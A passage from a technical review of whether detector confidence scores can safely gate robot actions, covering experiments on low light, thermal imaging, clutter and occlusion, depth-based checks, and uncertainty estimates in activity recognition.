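| YOLOv3, with flare removal and retraining | 0.71 | 100% | 7% |
| Faster R-CNN, original | 0.63 | 71% | 28% |
| Faster R-CNN, with flare removal and retraining | 0.81 | 95% | 61% |

The defence improves both detectors at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.8 YOLOv3 would pass fewer detections than before, because its scores now cluster between 0.59 and 0.82. The extra processing took 4–5 milliseconds per image, fast enough for use in a vehicle.

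The evaluation measured confidence scores, not whether detections were correct, and the researchers used the average score to decide when to stop retraining. A higher score is an improvement when the car is really there, but a detector that had become more confident about everything, including reflections and empty road, could have produced similar results. The framework also keeps every detection from the original detector, so it can't remove that detector's false alarms. Testing it for use with a gate would require counting wrong detections above the threshold on night scenes with and without flashing lights.

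### Mugs in the dark

A household robot works at closer range, often with small objects. In *Evaluating an Adaptive Multispectral Turret System for Autonomous Tracking*, Sachdeva, Ganeshkumar and colleagues (2025) built a motorized camera mount that follows a mug 0.9 m away. The mount carries a colour camera, a thermal camera and a light sensor. The researchers blended the two cameras' images in 11 proportions, from colour only to thermal only, and trained a small YOLO detector for each blend at each of three light levels. They also tested two ready-made detectors.

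These are average scores at the lowest light level, below 10 lux, for mugs of six colours.

| Detector | Orange | Blue | Black | White | Teal | Yellow | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made YOLOv11n, colour | 0.82 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Trained, colour only | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Trained, 40% colour and 60% thermal | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
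| Trained, thermal only | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The ready-made detector's mean score of 0.54 combines two different results. It scored four of the mugs at about 0.81 on average, not much lower than the 0.89 it gave the same four in bright light. The blue and black mugs scored zero, presumably because the detector never detected them. No mug scored near 0.54, so the mean does not reflect moderate uncertainty about every mug. A robot with a threshold of 0.7 would have picked up the four lighter mugs as usual without detecting the two dark ones.

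Adding the thermal picture made the dark mugs detectable again. With the 40/60 blend, all six mugs scored between 0.67 and 0.77, so all would pass a threshold of 0.65. At 0.7, the blue, white and yellow mugs would fail, although the ready-made detector had passed the white and yellow ones. The improvement in mean score over the ready-made detectors was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only six mugs and such large differences between them.

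Thermal images alone were a poor substitute for colour images in bright light, where the thermal-only detector averaged 0.31, compared with 0.92 for the colour-only detector. A mug at room temperature gives off about as much heat as the table it stands on, so a thermal camera may record little contrast between them. People and recently driven cars are usually warmer than their surroundings, so thermal cameras should help more with those. According to Sachdeva and colleagues, Gani and colleagues found that misaligned sensors and too few training images can cancel the benefit of adding another kind of camera.

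The best blend changed with the light, from 80% colour in bright light to 40% in the dark, so the system uses the light sensor to choose a detector. When the light drops below 10 lux, the software switches to a detector whose scores are typically 0.2 lower, and these scores might never reach a threshold set for the daytime detector. Each detector therefore needs its own threshold, chosen from labelled examples.

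The experiment can't show how often any of these detectors is confidently wrong. Sachdeva and colleagues averaged the score over frames with a detection and excluded clearly false detections. The trained detectors could recognize only the mug, and the test included no similar objects that they could misidentify as a mug. A test for a gate would put a bowl and a second mug on the table, vary the light in steps, and record for each frame the score, whether the box was on the requested mug, and whether that mug had a box.

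### Adding light

A robot can also carry its own lamp. Turkar and colleagues mounted a 50-watt light and a camera on Spot, a four-legged robot, and drove it through a dark drainage pipe 66 m long. Their system, NightHawk, adjusts the lamp's brightness and the camera's exposure time together. It rates each image with a neural network that estimates how easily software could find the same small details in another image. The rating is the average repeatability of the details multiplied by the square of their average reliability. The system tries different settings, models how they affect the rating, and keeps the best settings.

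With auto-exposure and no lamp, software could follow a detail for 2.3 frames on average. This rose to 4.7 frames with the lamp always at full power and to 6.9 with NightHawk. Compared with auto-exposure and no lamp, NightHawk also cut the exposure time from 15 to 7.8 milliseconds, which roughly halves the motion blur. At the entrance of the pipe, NightHawk set the lamp to only 54% of full power. Full power caused reflections from the wet walls and gave the picture a green tint.

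More light therefore helps, but only up to a point. The lamp would also draw a third of the robot's total output of 150 watts at full power. Finding new settings took about 20 seconds, during which the robot might have to stand still. This delay is acceptable when the robot is inspecting a pipe, but too long when it has to avoid a person.

The trial measured how well software could follow small details in images, which robots use to estimate their own movement. It did not test an object detector. Sharper, less noisy images should help a detector find objects that had disappeared in the dark, but they can't help it tell apart two similar mugs that it also confuses in daylight.

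### Recognizing a bad image

A robot could also check the image before it acts on the detections. This is especially useful for a driving robot. If the detector misses an obstacle, there is no low score to trigger the fallback, but the robot can still slow down because the image is too dark.

NightHawk checks the image rating and searches for new settings if the rating stays too far below its best value for a set number of frames. Waiting several frames prevents a brief flash from triggering a search. A gate could use the same signal to stop the robot, but a higher rating does not always mean better tracking. With the lamp at full power, images in the pipe received higher ratings than with NightHawk, but software tracked details for less time.

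Average brightness is an even weaker guide, because auto-exposure is designed to keep it constant. An image taken in a dim room can have normal brightness but a lot of noise and blur. Checking the exposure time and gain, or using a separate light sensor as Sachdeva and colleagues did, avoids this problem. None of these checks reliably shows that a mug is in deep shadow in an otherwise bright room, because they measure the image or the room as a whole.

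Using image quality to fine-tune the threshold has worked poorly so far. Taylor and colleagues tried to choose a separate threshold for each image from its pixels, the pattern of its scores, and the detector's internal features. All three methods failed tests that the researchers had specified in advance. Choosing the best threshold for each image in hindsight would have reduced errors, but they estimate that 87–91% of that advantage was due to chance. These results concern small adjustments to a threshold, so they don't rule out a cruder rule that stops the robot when the picture is almost black.

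Confidence scores can still be useful when images are poor. Ziaeetabar (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Predicates for Robust Manipulation Understanding under Degradation*, tested software that interprets videos of people handling objects, using estimated relations such as contact and grasp. The videos had problems including blur, changed lighting and hidden objects. Under moderate degradation, accuracy was 0.74 when the software gave less weight to low-confidence relations and 0.64 when it ignored confidence. These figures combine several kinds of degradation, so they don't show how useful the scores are when only the lighting changes. Under severe degradation, changed lighting was not among the most harmful problems.

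Some robots also predict confidence scores before they take a picture. *Look as You Leap* (Meng, Flores and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that chooses a route along which the robot's camera should keep a good view of an object or person. Running a detector on every possible view would take too long, so a small neural network estimates the score from the type of object and the camera's position relative to it. The network learned from detector scores on realistic simulated images. A separate calculation sets the score to zero if something blocks too much of the view.

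This network does not take light level as an input, so it predicts the same score for a view of a cup under a bright lamp and in the dark unless the designers account for lighting separately. If they reduce the score for dark areas, the size of the reduction is an assumption until they compare it with scores measured in the dark. The mug experiment suggests that using the same reduction for all objects would be wrong, since the ready-made detector stopped detecting the black mug but still gave the white one a score of 0.82.

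## Experiments on clutter and occlusion

The mugs in the lighting experiment were unobstructed, so only darkness could hide them. On a crowded table, other objects can block the camera's view of the target or look like it. The robot should move the camera or the obstacle if something hides the mug. When the mug is visible among similar objects, another view may not help, and the robot has to work out which mug the person wants. The same number of objects can cause either problem, so an experiment has to control their positions and record what the camera can see.

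### Counting the visible pixels

Yuanzhi He ran such an experiment in a simulator that labels each pixel with the object it belongs to. The target was a soup can, a milk carton or a tomato-sauce can. A wall of 3, 6, 9 or 12 other food items stood between the target and the camera as distractors. There were 25 random scenes for each target and each number of distractors.

For every scene, the simulator used the scene's geometry to count the target's pixels visible to the camera, so a detector's mistakes can't affect the count. A target with at least 40 such pixels counted as visible. Grounding DINO then searched the same picture for the target by name, and a score above 0.35 counted as a detection.

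| Distractors in the wall | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a visible target | 100% | 100% | 67% | 12% |
| Mean score | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Scenes above the threshold | 95% | 97% | 95% | 92% |

With 12 distractors, the wall hid the target in 88% of scenes, and the detector's confidence passed the 0.35 threshold in 91% of those. That threshold would therefore have let a robot act while the target was hidden in about 80% of all scenes with 12 distractors. The boxes in those scenes were on distractors of the same category as the target.

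A look-again gate would take another view in only 8% of the scenes with 12 distractors, although 88% needed one. Across all scenes, the score was no better than chance at distinguishing hidden from visible targets (AUROC 0.50).

Researchers who use the detector's score to judge whether moving the camera helps will also underestimate the benefit. The simulator rendered each scene from 24 other viewpoints, and the best of them always showed the target. Moving the camera to the best viewpoint therefore raised the share of visible targets from 12% to 100%, a gain of 88 percentage points. Measured by the detector's score, the gain was only 8 points, because the detector had already reported a target in 92% of scenes.

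### A wall and a ring

He then placed the distractors in a ring around the target, which left the camera's line of sight open. These are the results with 12 distractors.

| Layout | Scenes with a visible target | Scenes above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | 12% | 92% |
| Ring | all but one | about 40% |

With three distractors in the ring, every scene had passed the threshold. Because the wall produces false confidence, a grasping robot with this gate would act in most of the scenes where it can't see the target. The ring produces low scores with the target in plain view, so the robot would hold back in most of those scenes and unnecessarily move its camera or call a person.

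The ring result doesn't show how many of those pauses would be unnecessary, because he reports how often the detector passed its threshold but not where its boxes were. Some of the low-scoring boxes may have been on distractors, and the gate should stop those.

The cause of the drop is also unclear. He attributes it to the detector's confidence falling among many similar objects. But the wall contained just as many, and the score didn't fall there, so their position must matter as well as their number.

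In this experiment, a ring of distractors that hid nothing reduced the pass rate to 40%, so the score responded to clutter. Such rings are common in tests of robots on cluttered tables, and a researcher who called the ring "occlusion" might mistake this for a response to hidden targets.

### Other detectors and objects

Two other models were tested on the same task. OWLv2 is another open-vocabulary detector, and SAM 3 outlines the objects named in a short phrase and scores whether they are present. A detection counted as on target if it overlapped the visible part of the target by more than half.

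| Model | Correlation of score with visibility | Mean score, 3 distractors | Mean score, 12 distractors | On target, 3 distractors | On target, 12 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 29% | 0% |
| OWLv2 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 100% | 0% |
| SAM 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

The set-up nearly guarantees the zeros in the last column, since a target with fewer than 40 visible pixels leaves very little for a box to match. The scores are more informative. OWLv2's mean score fell by two thirds as the wall grew, so a low score gives some warning that the target is hidden, and its AUROC for separating visible from hidden targets was 0.76.

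Turning that warning into a threshold is difficult. When he set OWLv2's threshold low enough to keep 95% of the scenes with a visible target, it also passed 95% of the scenes with 12 distractors. A higher threshold would reject more scenes with hidden targets, but also more with visible ones. For SAM 3, 221 of the 300 scores were tied at 0.05, so no threshold can separate them.

The three models also use very different scales. A score of 0.2 would be low for Grounding DINO, but it is well above OWLv2's average even for a visible target. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a test that removes an essential part of an object from a photograph, gives an example of false confidence at that level. After the drain hole was removed from one photograph, OWLv2 marked the bubbler hole as the drain hole with a score of 0.2, twice one of its officially recommended thresholds.

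He repeated the Grounding DINO test with nine kinds of food and randomly scattered distractors, in 720 scenes. Cream cheese was never visible from the fixed camera, yet its mean score was about 0.60. Ketchup was visible in 88% of its scenes and averaged about 0.39. Going by these averages, raising the threshold to 0.5 would pass the hidden cream cheese and reject the visible ketchup. A single threshold for all objects therefore partly selects for products that the detector matches easily.

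The result also held in a second simulator, with 300 random piles of household objects from the YCB collection, a standard set for testing robots. Here the objects blocked each other from view, without an added wall. In the quarter of piles where the target was most visible, the mean score was 0.47, and 36% of the scenes had a box on the target. In the quarter where it was least visible, the mean score was still 0.44, but only 3% of the scenes had a box on the target.

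### Real video

To test outside simulation, He used 40 clips from DAVIS, a collection of videos in which people have outlined the main object in each frame. A frame counted as occluded if the object's visible area was below 30% of its usual size in that clip. Grounding DINO's mean score did fall in this test, from 0.73 for fully visible objects to 0.53 in occluded frames. It still reported the object in 99% of the 138 occluded frames, and 94% of those detections were off target.

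The occluded frames come from only nine clips. In three of them, another object of the same kind was in the picture, and none of their 39 occluded frames had a box on the right object. This is consistent with the detector switching to a similar object. The other six clips contained only one object of the kind, so switching can't explain why the box was on target in only 8% of their 99 occluded frames.

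Some of those 99 boxes may have been in the right place but counted as off target. Suppose a tree hides three quarters of a car, and the detector draws a box around the car's full length. The box's overlap with the visible quarter is only 0.25, so it counts as off target. The visible area can also shrink because the object has moved away from the camera. The video test is good evidence that a detection doesn't mean the tracked object is in clear view, but weaker evidence about how often the detector picked a different object.

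### How far the result reaches

The main pictures were only 224 by 224 pixels. In the ring, a fully visible target covered about 209 pixels, roughly a 14-by-14 square. Labels were unreadable at that size, so a detector had little to help it tell a soup can from a can of tomato sauce. A robot with a sharper camera, or one that moves closer, might do better.

Even with the target fully visible, only 29% of Grounding DINO's confident boxes were on it, because the model's best box tended to enclose the whole cluster. Its results therefore don't show occlusion breaking a gate that had worked well. *SpurLens* (2025), a study of misleading cues in image models, also found many wrong boxes with fairly high confidence from Grounding DINO, though it gives only examples. OWLv2 is a cleaner test of occlusion because all its confident detections were correct before anything hid the target.

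The distractors were deliberately similar to the target and stood directly in front of it. With a cereal box in front of a mug, the score might fall as it should, because a cereal box is a poor match for "mug". None of these experiments involved moving a robot arm, and he lists trials on physical robots, other kinds of occluders and moving scenes among the tests still to do.

These limits matter for Hu and colleagues' grasping robot, which also uses Grounding DINO. Its gate, set at 0.5, combines the target's score with the gripper's, so a target score of 0.40 would open it if the gripper's score were 0.9. The higher threshold alone would therefore not have protected this robot in the scenes with a wall.

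If the recovery rule applies to the target's own score, a score of 0.40 would pause the arm because it is below the rule's limit of 0.6. The arm would stay paused until the score reached 0.8, and no mean score in the simulated scenes was that high. But hidden cream cheese and chocolate pudding averaged just over 0.6 behind 12 distractors, enough to keep the gate open without triggering the pause.

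The robot trials show no sign of this failure. The robot succeeded in 423 of 450 trials, so the gripper went to a wrong object in at most 27, provided the researchers measured success against the real target. Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to slow camera movement, blocked camera positions and reflections from metal. Their nine objects were mostly unlike one another, and the camera worked from about 23 cm away. The simulated results are a reason to test this gate with two similar bolts, one behind the other, but they don't show that it fails with objects as different as a bolt, a peanut and a battery.

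### Remembering where the target was

If a robot saw the target before something blocked the view, it could compare each new box with the remembered position and reject boxes that are too far away. This takes less effort than moving the camera.

He tested with both detectors whether the distance from the box to the remembered position could separate hidden from visible targets. For Grounding DINO, it did no better than chance. For OWLv2, the AUROC was 0.72 when the remembered position was perfect, but an error of ten pixels reduced it to 0.53. The objects that hide a target stand directly in front of it, so a box on one of them is in almost the right place in the picture.

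### Moving the camera

The last of He's experiments compared a fixed view with several views in 40 simulated scenes. Five similar-sized distractors hid a soup can from the fixed camera. One method kept to this view because Grounding DINO's mean score of 0.44 was above the threshold. The other searched more viewpoints and combined the three that scored highest for the target's presence. Both used SAM 3 and a depth image to calculate the can's position.

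| | Fixed view | Three combined views |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Grounding DINO score | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Scenes in which the target could be located | 5% | 100% |
| Position within 10 cm | 2% | 58% |
| Position within 8 cm | 0% | 22% |

The extra views clearly helped, but locating the target in this sense is far from enough to grasp it. The median error was 9.8 cm. In the main experiment the distractors stood only 3.5 to 5.5 cm from the target, and with similar spacing an error of 10 cm could send the gripper to a neighbouring can. Part of the error arises because the target is still partly hidden in the new views, which shifts the centre of its visible area.

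The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of moving the camera, selecting views and merging them, because the second method did all three. Nobody measured how long the camera movements would take. The selection still relied on a presence score, so a view with an especially clear distractor could have ranked highly.

Shi, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *VISO-Grasp*, tested a physical robot arm that has a camera on its wrist and must grasp a named object partly or completely hidden by others. A vision-language model describes each object by its colour, pattern and position relative to the others, and Grounding DINO uses these descriptions to find the objects. If the target isn't visible, the vision-language model infers what may be covering it. The robot then removes the obstacle or moves its camera around it, and combines its grasp estimates from successive views.

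They tested each version of the system in eight scenes, five times each.

| Version | Targets grasped, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Full system | 35 |
| Without combining grasps across views | 28 |
| Fixed view from the starting position | 24 |
| Fixed view from above | 21 |

The full system grasped 11 more targets than the version that stayed at its starting position. A trial ended only after the fourth failure of a given kind, so these numbers include runs with earlier failed grasps.

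The hardest scene was the one most like the simulated walls. The target was a purple cup at the bottom of a pile, with other cups on top. The full system grasped it in three of five trials, and each of the other versions grasped it in one. In another scene, with the camera fixed overhead, the system often mistook a tube of Pringles for a "red can".

He says this robot uses the detector's confidence to decide when to move, but Shi and colleagues describe other triggers. The search for a hidden target starts when the detector doesn't find it, and rules about the objects' heights and positions determine whether the camera moves. The final gate tests the estimated quality of the grasp. The trials therefore support moving the camera but provide little evidence about gates on detection scores. The system could still make the error seen in the simulated scenes, because mislabeling another cup as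 the target would not trigger a search.

### Clutter and failed tasks

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model instead of a separate detector. This kind of network turns a camera image and an instruction directly into arm movements. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) measured how clutter affects such models.

Counting distractors is a crude measure of clutter, as the wall and the ring show. Rasouli and colleagues instead started from feature congestion, a measure that vision scientists developed for human viewers. It calculates how much colour, contrast and edge direction vary within small areas of a picture, at several scales. Both a busy tablecloth and extra objects raise it. The team combined the values for the robot's view and a view from above, since a single picture leaves out whatever is hidden from that viewpoint.

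The simulation experiments used 6,000 scenes with 1 to 12 household objects added at random. They excluded scenes in which more than half of the target was hidden, and distractors that would make the instruction ambiguous, such as a second can of cola when the robot was told to fetch one. The table shows the three models tested on every task.

| Model | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Success without touching a distractor |
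|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74% | 48% | 10% |
| π0 | 71% | 47% | 9% |
| SpatialVLA | 59% | 24% | 8% |

The last column also refers to the cluttered scenes. Each model's success rate fell by at least 24 percentage points in clutter, and most of the remaining successes involved a collision. In some failures, the robot picked up the wrong object. One model picked up a screwdriver instead of a spoon and, another time, a blue, box-shaped tin of Spam instead of a green can of 7UP. The objects in each pair belong to different categories, so robots can confuse objects even when the distractors were carefully chosen to be distinct from the target.

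Success fell as the clutter measure rose, but adding more than about five distractors made little further difference, and most of the harm from occlusion had occurred by the time about 20% of the target was hidden. *Distracted Robot* also lists separate success figures for scenes with and without occlusion. These add up to the overall success rate, so they appear to be shares of all trials, and the low figures for occluded scenes would then partly reflect the number of such scenes.

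The models often failed in different scenes. None of the three succeeded in more than 48% of the scenes, but at least one succeeded in 67%. This is encouraging for a check based on disagreement between models, though Rasouli and colleagues did not test one.

They then trained π0 further on 42 examples of each skill, all without distractors, and tested it on a physical arm in 216 arrangements with 0 to 16 distractors. Success again fell as clutter rose, and even a single distractor sometimes made the robot confuse its target.

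Overall success rose from 47% to 65% when the researchers added 45 training examples of cluttered scenes for each skill. Collisions fell from 38% to 27% of trials, and failed grasps from 29% to 23%. But the model trained with these added examples had about twice as many examples as the first, and the researchers did not compare it with one given 45 extra examples of uncluttered tables per skill. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from training on more examples, rather than from the clutter in them.

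These experiments measure whether the task failed, but not whether a confidence score would have predicted the failure. The models moved the arm without a confidence gate. A gate would need a score from another source, and the models' training may make that score harder to get. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports that training such a model only to produce actions encourages "almost unconditional grasping". Even with a single object on the table, the model tended to grasp it whether or not it matched the instruction.

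Another approach is to paint over objects that don't belong to the task before the model receives the image, as Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) do in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*. In scenes dense with distractors, their method succeeded 77.5% of the time, compared with 43.0% for the best existing method they tested. The software still has to decide which object is the target, and if it picks the wrong mug, it will paint over the right one and give the model a clean picture of the wrong one.

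### Checking a detection against depth

Researchers have long tried to check a detection with a method that makes different mistakes. In *Never Mind the Bounding Boxes, Here's the SAND Filters* (SAND stands for "sampling the network density"), Sui, Ye and Jenkins (2018) combined a detector for colour images with a geometric test on the depth image.

The detector keeps all its boxes, however low they score. The software has a three-dimensional model of each object and tries 625 positions and orientations, placing more of them in boxes with higher scores. For each one, it calculates the surface points that a depth camera would record and compares them with the points the camera actually recorded. It then concentrates on the best matches, varies them slightly and repeats the process 200 times.

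Each candidate gets a weight,

*W* = α × *N*/*N*<sub>b</sub> + β × *N*/*N*<sub>r</sub> + γ × *c*,

where *N* is the number of matching points, *N*<sub>b</sub> the number of recorded points in the box, *N*<sub>r</sub> the number of points in the calculated view, and *c* the detector's score. Only the final weight has to pass a threshold.

Suppose α and β are 0.4, γ is 0.2, and the robot is looking for a mug. A bowl has a detection score of 0.9, but only 30% of its points match in each comparison, so its weight is 0.42. The mug is partly in shadow and scores only 0.3, but 90% of its points match in each comparison, so its weight is 0.78. With a threshold of 0.5 on the detector's score alone, the robot would have picked the bowl and discarded the mug.

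In a sorting test with a physical robot, the system put 37 of 42 objects in the right place. Three of the five failures occurred during grasping, and in the other two the system couldn't find the object.

In *Robust Object Estimation using Generative-Discriminative Inference for Secure Robotics Applications* (2018), Liu, Costantini and colleagues compared the SAND filter with Faster R-CNN at a confidence threshold of 0.5. The robot had to pick up a can of Coke in an ordinary scene, in the dark, behind other objects and with a brown cover around the can. Both methods worked in the ordinary scene. Faster R-CNN did not find the can in the other three, and its only detection in the dark was wrong. With the SAND filter, the robot picked up the can every time.

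Four scenes are only enough for a demonstration. *GRIP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which presents a later version of the method by some of the same researchers, says that the study provided "limited evaluations". Faster R-CNN mostly failed by missing the can, so the comparison is better evidence for keeping low-scoring boxes than for catching confident mistakes. The larger test on recorded images was less one-sided. The SAND filter placed more objects within 10 cm of their true position with eight of the ten network designs and fewer with the other two.

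A depth check requires an accurate model of each object, which a household robot won't have for everything it encounters. It also can't distinguish objects of the same shape. If a second mug of the same design scores 0.88 and 90% of its points match, its weight is 0.90, and the robot picks it instead of the requested mug at 0.78. The original method assumes the scene contains only one object of each kind.

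## Gates tested on recorded data and in simulation

In He's simulated scenes, the detector's score stayed above the threshold while a wall of food items hid the target. That experiment did not use a gate to make any decisions. Researchers can test something closer to a working robot by applying a gate to a model's outputs and working out what the robot would have done. Gaus and colleagues did this with recordings of people's activities and with a simple simulated robot. Two other studies did it with predictions of a person's next action and with simulated stacking tasks.

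### Seven scores for the same decision

Gaus and colleagues trained a network to recognize what a person is doing, and tested it on three datasets.

| Dataset | Recordings | Activities | Test cases | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D | first-person video | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% |
| iAssist | motion sensors and gaze | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% |
| GTEA | activities with gaze | 20 | 1,954 | 46% |

The researchers calculated seven uncertainty scores for every case. Four came from the softmax outputs of a single run, two from 30 runs with dropout, and one from an ensemble of three networks.

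Even scores from a single run can give different results. Suppose the network gives three activities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one case, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in another. Least confidence, which is one minus the top output, is 0.4 in both cases. The second case is more certain by the margin between the top two outputs, which grows from 0.3 to 0.4, but less certain by entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, which rises from 0.90 to 0.95.

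These differences hardly mattered on EGO4D. The table shows how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones, and how often its gate made the same decision as a softmax entropy gate when both acted on the same share of cases.

| Score | AUROC | Same decision as softmax entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.666 | – |
| Softmax margin | 0.666 | 97.9% |
| Softmax least confidence | 0.666 | 97.9% |
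| Dropout, entropy | 0.647 | 98.1% |
| Dropout, variance between runs | 0.660 | 99.2% |
| Ensemble, entropy | 0.673 | 99.5% |

(The seventh score, variation ratio, normally equals least confidence when there is only one run, so its nearly identical result is no surprise.)

Two unrelated gates that each act on 90% of cases would agree on 82% of all cases by chance, but at 50% coverage they would agree on only half. The dropout entropy gate's agreement never fell below 97.8% at any coverage tested. Running this network 30 times gave almost no benefit over running it once. Because these scores lead to nearly the same decisions, a designer also can't use one to catch another's confident mistakes.

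Changing the threshold had a much larger effect than changing the confidence measure. When the gate accepted only the most confident 10% of cases, the error rate fell from 36.5% to 19.9%. Replacing entropy with margin changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Per 100 cases, the strict gate avoids about 34 wrong actions and gives up about 55 right ones. By the cost rule described earlier, the gate is better than always acting if an error costs more than about 2.6 times as much as a deferral. The robot would still be wrong in one in five of the actions it did take. With a perfect ranking, it could have acted on 63 of the 100 cases without a mistake.

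The comparison is somewhat uneven because it sets a drop from full coverage to 10% against a change of score at fixed coverage. Moving the threshold less would have a smaller effect. The comparison is still good evidence about where to focus effort on a network like this one.

### Collisions in a narrow passage

The same researchers then connected the EGO4D gate to a simulated robot that had to go left, straight or right through a passage. A wrong manoeuvre could cause a collision. If the gate was closed, the robot used a cautious fallback, which carried a fixed penalty.

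Loosening the threshold raised the collision rate from 0.07 to 0.35 and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. When the robot acted in about 40% of cases, four of the scores gave nearly the same collision rates. This matches the result on recordings, but the simulation adds little independent evidence because it used the same network and scores, and a robot that acts more often has more chances to collide.

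The link between activity and manoeuvre was also arbitrary. The researchers numbered the seven activities from 0 to 6 and used the remainder after division by 3, so activities 0, 3 and 6 all meant "left". If the network mistook activity 0 for activity 3, the robot still made the right move. The collision rates therefore come from an invented task, and Gaus and colleagues say that the simulation can't replace a test on a physical robot.

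### How accurate a model must be before its score helps

A network that has learned almost nothing gets some answers right by luck, and there is no reason to expect those answers to score higher than its wrong ones. A gate on such a network would mostly defer at random. Gaus and colleagues trained the same network on 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% of the training data, three times each, to find out when the score starts to help separate correct answers from wrong ones.

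For each trained network, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error, which is positive if wrong answers tend to be more uncertain than right ones. They called a network competent for gating if this correlation was reliably above zero in all three runs and had a standard deviation below 0.05 across them. Networks met both conditions once their accuracy reached about 33% on GTEA, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on iAssist.

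No single accuracy is enough for every dataset, partly because the number of activities varies. Random guessing among GTEA's 20 activities would be right only 5% of the time. The researchers think overlap between activities and differences in how often they occur also matter. If 60% of the recordings showed one activity, a network could reach 60% accuracy by always naming it, without learning which cases are hard.

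The three figures are rough because they come from five amounts of training data, with three runs of each. The test is also easy to pass. The correlation can't reach 1 because every answer is either right or wrong, and at EGO4D's error rate a perfect ranking would give about 0.83. EGO4D passed with 0.29, even though its most confident answers were wrong 20% of the time.

Studies of vision-language models have found similar results. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested eight uncertainty methods on 12 models that answer questions about medical images, and found that the methods worked worst where the models were least accurate. *The Art of Saying Maybe* tested 18 models on six datasets and found that larger models consistently gave better uncertainty estimates. Larger models were not reliably better calibrated in the medical comparison described earlier, but calibration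 is separate from ranking quality.

The weaker the model, the less its confidence score helps to find its errors, so a gate may not make up for a weak model.

### Activities the network had never seen

Most worryingly, Gaus and colleagues found that the network was no less confident about activities missing from the list of labels than about known ones. They held out 20% of the activities at random. On EGO4D, the network's mean top output was 0.74 for these unseen activities and 0.66 for known ones.

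The AUROC for telling the two groups apart was 0.35. *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) defines AUROC in this use as the chance that a random known case ranks above a random unseen one. At 0.35, the unseen activity got the higher confidence in about 65% of pairs. The abstract of the paper that reported this result describes detection of new activities as "near chance". That fits iAssist (0.49) and perhaps GTEA (0.42), but 0.35 is clearly worse than chance.

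Every answer about an unseen activity is wrong, so a gate on this network would tend to pass these errors more readily than answers about familiar activities. The researchers attribute this to movements and visual features that unseen activities share with known ones, which lead the network to assign them the nearest label. A recording of somebody pouring milk might look like an unusually clear example of pouring water.

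A designer couldn't rely on reversing the score to raise the AUROC from 0.35 to 0.65. When the researchers held out the rarest activities instead of random ones, the AUROC on EGO4D was 0.67, and reversing the score would have lowered it to 0.33. Twenty percent of seven activities is only one or two, so the difference between 0.35 and 0.67 may depend on which ones they held out.

Image classifiers had often done much better. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) collected published results, including AUROCs of about 0.90 for telling CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers. But CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, which look nothing like house numbers. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that unfamiliar images were far harder to detect when they were close to the training data. Most unfamiliar objects a household robot meets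 will be of this kind, such as a measuring jug that resembles a mug.

More complex estimators didn't help much in those tests either. In one comparison in the 2021 collection, covering many pairs of datasets, softmax confidence scored 0.726, dropout 0.735 and an ensemble 0.728.

The medical study produced a similar failure without unfamiliar images by hiding the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Accuracy necessarily collapsed, but the models' uncertainty barely changed. Gaus and colleagues conclude that a robot likely to meet new categories needs a separate mechanism for detecting them, which they did not build or test.

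### A fall in error that doesn't add up

The network performed better on damaged recordings of familiar activities. The researchers removed up to half of the frames, added random noise or shuffled frames. With half the frames missing, accuracy on EGO4D was still 60.8%, and uncertainty ranked errors about as well as before.

They also report that a threshold set for 80% coverage on clean data cut the error on these damaged recordings from 38.8% to 11.5%, which conflicts with their other figures. If the gate deferred 20 of 100 cases and all 20 were errors, 18.8 errors would remain among the 80 actions, a rate of 23.5%. Even a gate with a perfect ranking would have to defer about 31 cases to reach 11.5%. This ranking was far from perfect, since even the most confident tenth of cases had an error rate of 19.9% on clean data.

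Missing frames raised mean uncertainty only from 0.803 to 0.813, so they probably didn't make the network so uncertain that few cases passed. These means are also inconsistent with the threshold of 0.476. If uncertainty runs from 0 to 1 and 80% of clean cases lie at or below the threshold, the clean mean can't be higher than about 0.58. The threshold and the means may use different scales, or the gate may have passed far fewer cases than intended. Until this is resolved, the 11.5% is not usable evidence that a gate protects a robot when its input gets worse.

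The GTEA result is odd in the opposite direction. The error was 56.0% with and without the gate, although uncertainty ranked errors nearly as well as on EGO4D. With such a ranking, deferring the least certain fifth should have lowered the error somewhat. The unchanged error would make sense if the gate had deferred nothing. The researchers' explanation is that GTEA was near the accuracy at which scores become useful, but GTEA was 13 points above its limit, while EGO4D was only 5.5 points above its own.

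On iAssist, the error reportedly fell from 3.47% to 0.10%, which is at least possible at 80% coverage. But the 3.47% seems to be the error on clean data. With half the frames missing, accuracy was 93.5%, so the error without a gate would have been about 6.5%.

None of these tests changed the lighting or put objects in front of each other. Missing frames interrupt a movement, which is different from a dark room that can hide a mug in every frame. The network also had to give one answer for every recording, so it could not miss something entirely, as an object detector can. Estimators may well be interchangeable for object detectors too, but this study doesn't test that.

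### Guessing what a person will do next

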